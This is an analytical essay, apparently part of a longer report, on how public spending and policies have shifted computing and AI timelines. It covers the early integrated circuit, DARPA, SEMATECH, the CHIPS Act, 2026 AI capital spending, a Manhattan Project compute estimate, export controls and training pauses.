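The early integrated circuit is the best historical case for measuring a shift, because there are records of how much the government bought each year. The first chips cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, and missiles and spacecraft were among the few products in which the savings in weight and power justified the price. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo guidance computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, and the Minuteman II missile programme had become the largest buyer by 1965. That year a comparable Fairchild chip for ordinary customers sold for 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965).

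The military contributed much less to the invention itself. Texas Instruments paid for most of Jack Kilby's work on the integrated circuit, and Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize. The military also spread knowledge by requiring each supplier to share enough of its design and methods for a second company to make an identical chip.

History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* credits bulk government purchases with the steep fall in manufacturing costs. We can roughly test this using its sales figures. Costs of early semiconductors fell by 20–30% each time cumulative output doubled, so we can estimate when other customers alone would have bought enough chips to bring costs down to the same level. The table uses sales in dollars as a proxy for the number of chips, and its 1969 figure comes from Mowery.

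| End of year | All chip sales to date | Non-government sales to date | Cost per chip without government purchases | Date when non-government sales reached the same total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $61 million | $7 million | 2.0–3.0 times as high | June 1966 | 17 months |
| 1965 | $140 million | $29 million | 1.7–2.2 times as high | April 1967 | 16 months |
| 1966 | $288 million | $99 million | 1.4–1.7 times as high | April 1968 | 16 months |
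| 1967 | $516 million | $229 million | 1.3–1.5 times as high | May 1969 | 16 months |

The delay hardly changes from year to year, consistent with the fixed-shift claim. The saving per chip shrinks because a 16-month lead is worth less once sales growth slows.

The true delay could be shorter or longer than 16 months. It would be shorter if the government bought a smaller share of chips than assumed, which is likely because the military paid more per chip, so its share of the dollars overstates its share of the chips. One of Mowery's tables also puts the government's share of sales in 1965 at 55%, not the 72% used here. But the calculation also assumes that companies would have bought just as many chips at two or three times the cost, and many of them surely wouldn't have, which would make the delay longer. This last error is probably the largest, so a delay of several years is plausible.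 Even so, the long-run cost trend shows no detectable change around 1965. The purchases brought cheaper chips forward and gave American chipmakers a lead over European ones, whose governments mostly bought from established defence suppliers.

### From VHSIC to the CHIPS Act

By 1978 the government was buying only 10% of the chips sold in the United States, so its influence had shrunk. In 1980 the Defense Department started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC) to get better military chips. The department planned to spend slightly over $200 million in six years, but the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) credits it mainly with pushing American chipmakers towards longer-term research of their own.

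A cheaper programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did much better. Its spending on chip design rose from under $15 million in 1979 to over $93 million in 1982. DARPA let university researchers publish freely and paid for a service that turned their designs into working chips within ten weeks. It also supported reduced instruction set computing (RISC), which makes processors faster by simplifying the instructions they carry out. IBM had pioneered RISC but was slow to sell it because it feared losing sales of its large computers. Sun Microsystems grew out of the DARPA-funded research, and 80% of its first-year sales were to universities buying workstations with DARPA money.

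DARPA's programme is the best post-war candidate for having changed the worldwide growth rate of computing, because its timing fits the much faster fall in the cost of computing that began around 1985. The machines don't fit the programme as well, since Nordhaus attributes the rapid progress of that period to computers built on Intel's own line of processors. Competition among makers of personal computers could explain the acceleration just as well.

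From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government and five computer companies spent about ¥70 billion (roughly $300 million) on shared chip research, with the government paying around 40%. Japanese companies went on to dominate the memory chip market. But the capacity of the newest memory chips kept quadrupling every three years, as it had before, so the project mainly changed Japan's share of the market.

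In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers that could reason with logical rules, and it spent over ¥50 billion on the project in about ten years. Researchers built working machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the specialised ones had no commercial advantage. The project had more effect on foreign budgets, since in 1983 DARPA used the Japanese threat to argue for a $600 million Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to make AI programs a thousand times as fast and put them into vehicles, cockpits and naval command. Neither programme visibly affected the price of computing.

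American chipmakers responded to Japanese competition in 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium with a yearly budget of $200 million, half of it federal. The members had planned to share their most sensitive manufacturing methods, but they were competitors and never did, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought. American companies regained market share in the early 1990s. Mowery attributes much of this recovery to the decline of Japanese manufacturers and to new Korean and Taiwanese factories that bought American equipment.

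SEMATECH could also have affected the global rate of progress. It helped the industry agree on five-year roadmaps, and in the mid-1990s chipmakers went from a new manufacturing generation every three years to one every two. But cost per calculation fell no faster after 1995 than in the ten years before. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million. The members may have stopped duplicating each other's work, or public money may have partly replaced their own.

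The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories in the United States and $11 billion for research over five years. The factory money is for moving production. TSMC, for example, began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 with a process it was already running in Taiwan, so the chips were no better than before. The research money could affect the global rate of progress, but it adds only about 2% to the roughly $100 billion the world spends on hardware research each year. Even if the increase were permanent and displaced no private money, the research model in the previous section implies that chips would end up at most four months ahead, and AI milestones would arrive less than three weeks sooner.

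### Public and private money in 2026

Private spending on AI is now much larger than any of these programmes. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' October forecasts of their 2026 capital spending.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

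The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounted for most of the growth.

Public spending is harder to add up because governments announce multi-year totals and often count private money they hope to attract. The next table gives the sums as announced.

| Public programme | Sum | Period |
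|---|---|---|
| United States, CHIPS Act factories and research | $50 billion | Five years from 2022 |
| United States, first investments in the Genesis Mission | $320 million | Announced December 2025 |
| United States, federal quantum research | About $1 billion | Each year |
| China, third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) | From 2024, over many years |
| European Union, fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | Announced 2025 |
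| United Kingdom, quantum strategy | £2.5 billion | Ten years from 2024 |

The four companies are spending about $2 billion a day. At that rate, their spending equals China's entire chip fund in 24 days and the first Genesis Mission investments in about four hours.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI systems can use them for research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission may well speed up some sciences, but on its budget it can't noticeably speed up the training of frontier AI models.

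How far public money shifts a field's timeline depends on how much others already spend. A billion dollars a year is a substantial share of the world's spending on quantum research. Adding the same amount to the $730 billion invested in AI every year would bring AI milestones forward by only about five hours, assuming that effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

Governments may have more influence over AI through permits, land and electricity than through their budgets. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Faster approvals might shorten such delays, but extra public money would do little.

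### An AI Manhattan Project at 2026 prices

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, that the US government will seriously consider one around 2026 or 2027. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that his premises about investment and military importance are plausible, but disputes that they would lead to a government takeover of AI research.

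Berg and Ho calculated how large a training run such a project could pay for. Their method multiplies five things:

training run = yearly budget × share spent on hardware × computing speed per dollar over three years × length of the run × share of the chips' speed actually used

They assumed spending of $244 billion a year, 80% of it on hardware, and a 100-day training run at 40% of the chips' rated speed. They also assumed that a dollar of hardware initially bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, that this figure rose by 30% a year, and that using 8-bit arithmetic doubled the result. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's projected sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹, and they settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. They expected the ordinary trend, in which training compute grows fourfold a year, to reach that amount about two years later.

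We can redo the first calculation for a project that starts in 2027 and takes over investment on the scale of the four companies' 2026 spending.

1. The yearly budget rises from $244 billion to $730 billion.
2. Chips have had two more years to improve. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a dollar buys 4.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in 2027, and the same rate continues during the project.
3. The other assumptions stay the same. The result is about 9 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2029, or 44,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run.
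4. On Berg and Ho's schedule, the largest ordinary run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ at about that time. The project's run is 4.6 times as large, which puts it 1.1 years ahead.

The lead has therefore fallen from two years to about 13 months, even though the budget has tripled, because the ordinary trend has had two more years to grow. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, a 13-month lead in training compute is worth just over seven months of AI progress. The lead also depends on the baseline. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from the 4 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 3, xAI's early-2025 model, it reaches about 10³⁰ operations by the end of 2029 and the project has no lead.

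Almost all of any lead would again come from pooling rival companies' chips. If the government spent the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did, about $250 billion a year, on top of the companies' $730 billion, the training run would be a third larger and the lead would grow by another two and a half months.

The larger project would need about 12 gigawatts of electricity, based on scaling up Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts and assuming chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Berg and Ho also point out that a war over Taiwan, one of the events most likely to prompt such a project, could cut off its supply of chips.

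### Export controls and tariffs

Governments can also slow AI down. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has repeatedly changed which chips companies may sell. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

The controls on equipment are better evidence of delay. China has never been able to buy EUV lithography machines. SMIC, its leading manufacturer, was making 7-nanometre chips three to four years after TSMC. SMIC's first chips approaching the next full generation appeared in late 2025, more than five years after TSMC's. The growing lag looks like a lower growth rate, but two generations are too few to establish a trend, and SMIC was already behind before the restrictions began.

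The gap in AI models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. If controls left Chinese developers with a fifth of the computing they would otherwise have had, the formula for one-off gains, applied in reverse, implies a lag of about eight months. That is close to Epoch's estimate, but the gap also reflects differences in money and talent, and Chinese developers can narrow it by learning from American models.

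These delays apply to China, but AI timelines usually concern the first system anywhere to reach a milestone, and the leading developers are American. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, so the controls may slightly help the leading developers. The controls would delay the milestone mainly if a Chinese developer would otherwise have reached it first, or if lost sales led chip companies to do less research.

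A 25% tariff on all servers would raise the cost of owning a data centre by about 15%, since servers make up 60% of that cost. This would delay a developer with a fixed budget by around three weeks. The United States imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, but exempted chips for American data centres, so the tariff had almost no effect on the leading developers.

### Pauses and limits on training

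In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers did not pause, so the letter provides no evidence about how much a pause would delay progress.

How long a one-year pause delays AI milestones depends on what stops. If spending, chip improvement and research on algorithms all stop, every later milestone arrives a year late. If only the growth in training compute stops and researchers keep improving algorithms threefold a year, developers end the year with a quarter of the training compute they would have had, and the delay is under seven months. If companies also keep buying better chips during the pause, they can start much larger runs as soon as it ends. Milestones due during the pause would still be late, but later ones might arrive nearly on time.

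A permanent cap on training compute would have a much larger effect because it would lower the growth rate. If only algorithms improved, effective compute would grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold, and each milestone would take 2.3 times as long to reach. A milestone that needs a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years instead of 2.8. The wait would be longer if the cap also covered the compute that researchers need for experiments, and shorter if developers broke the rules or found ways to use more compute to run models after training.
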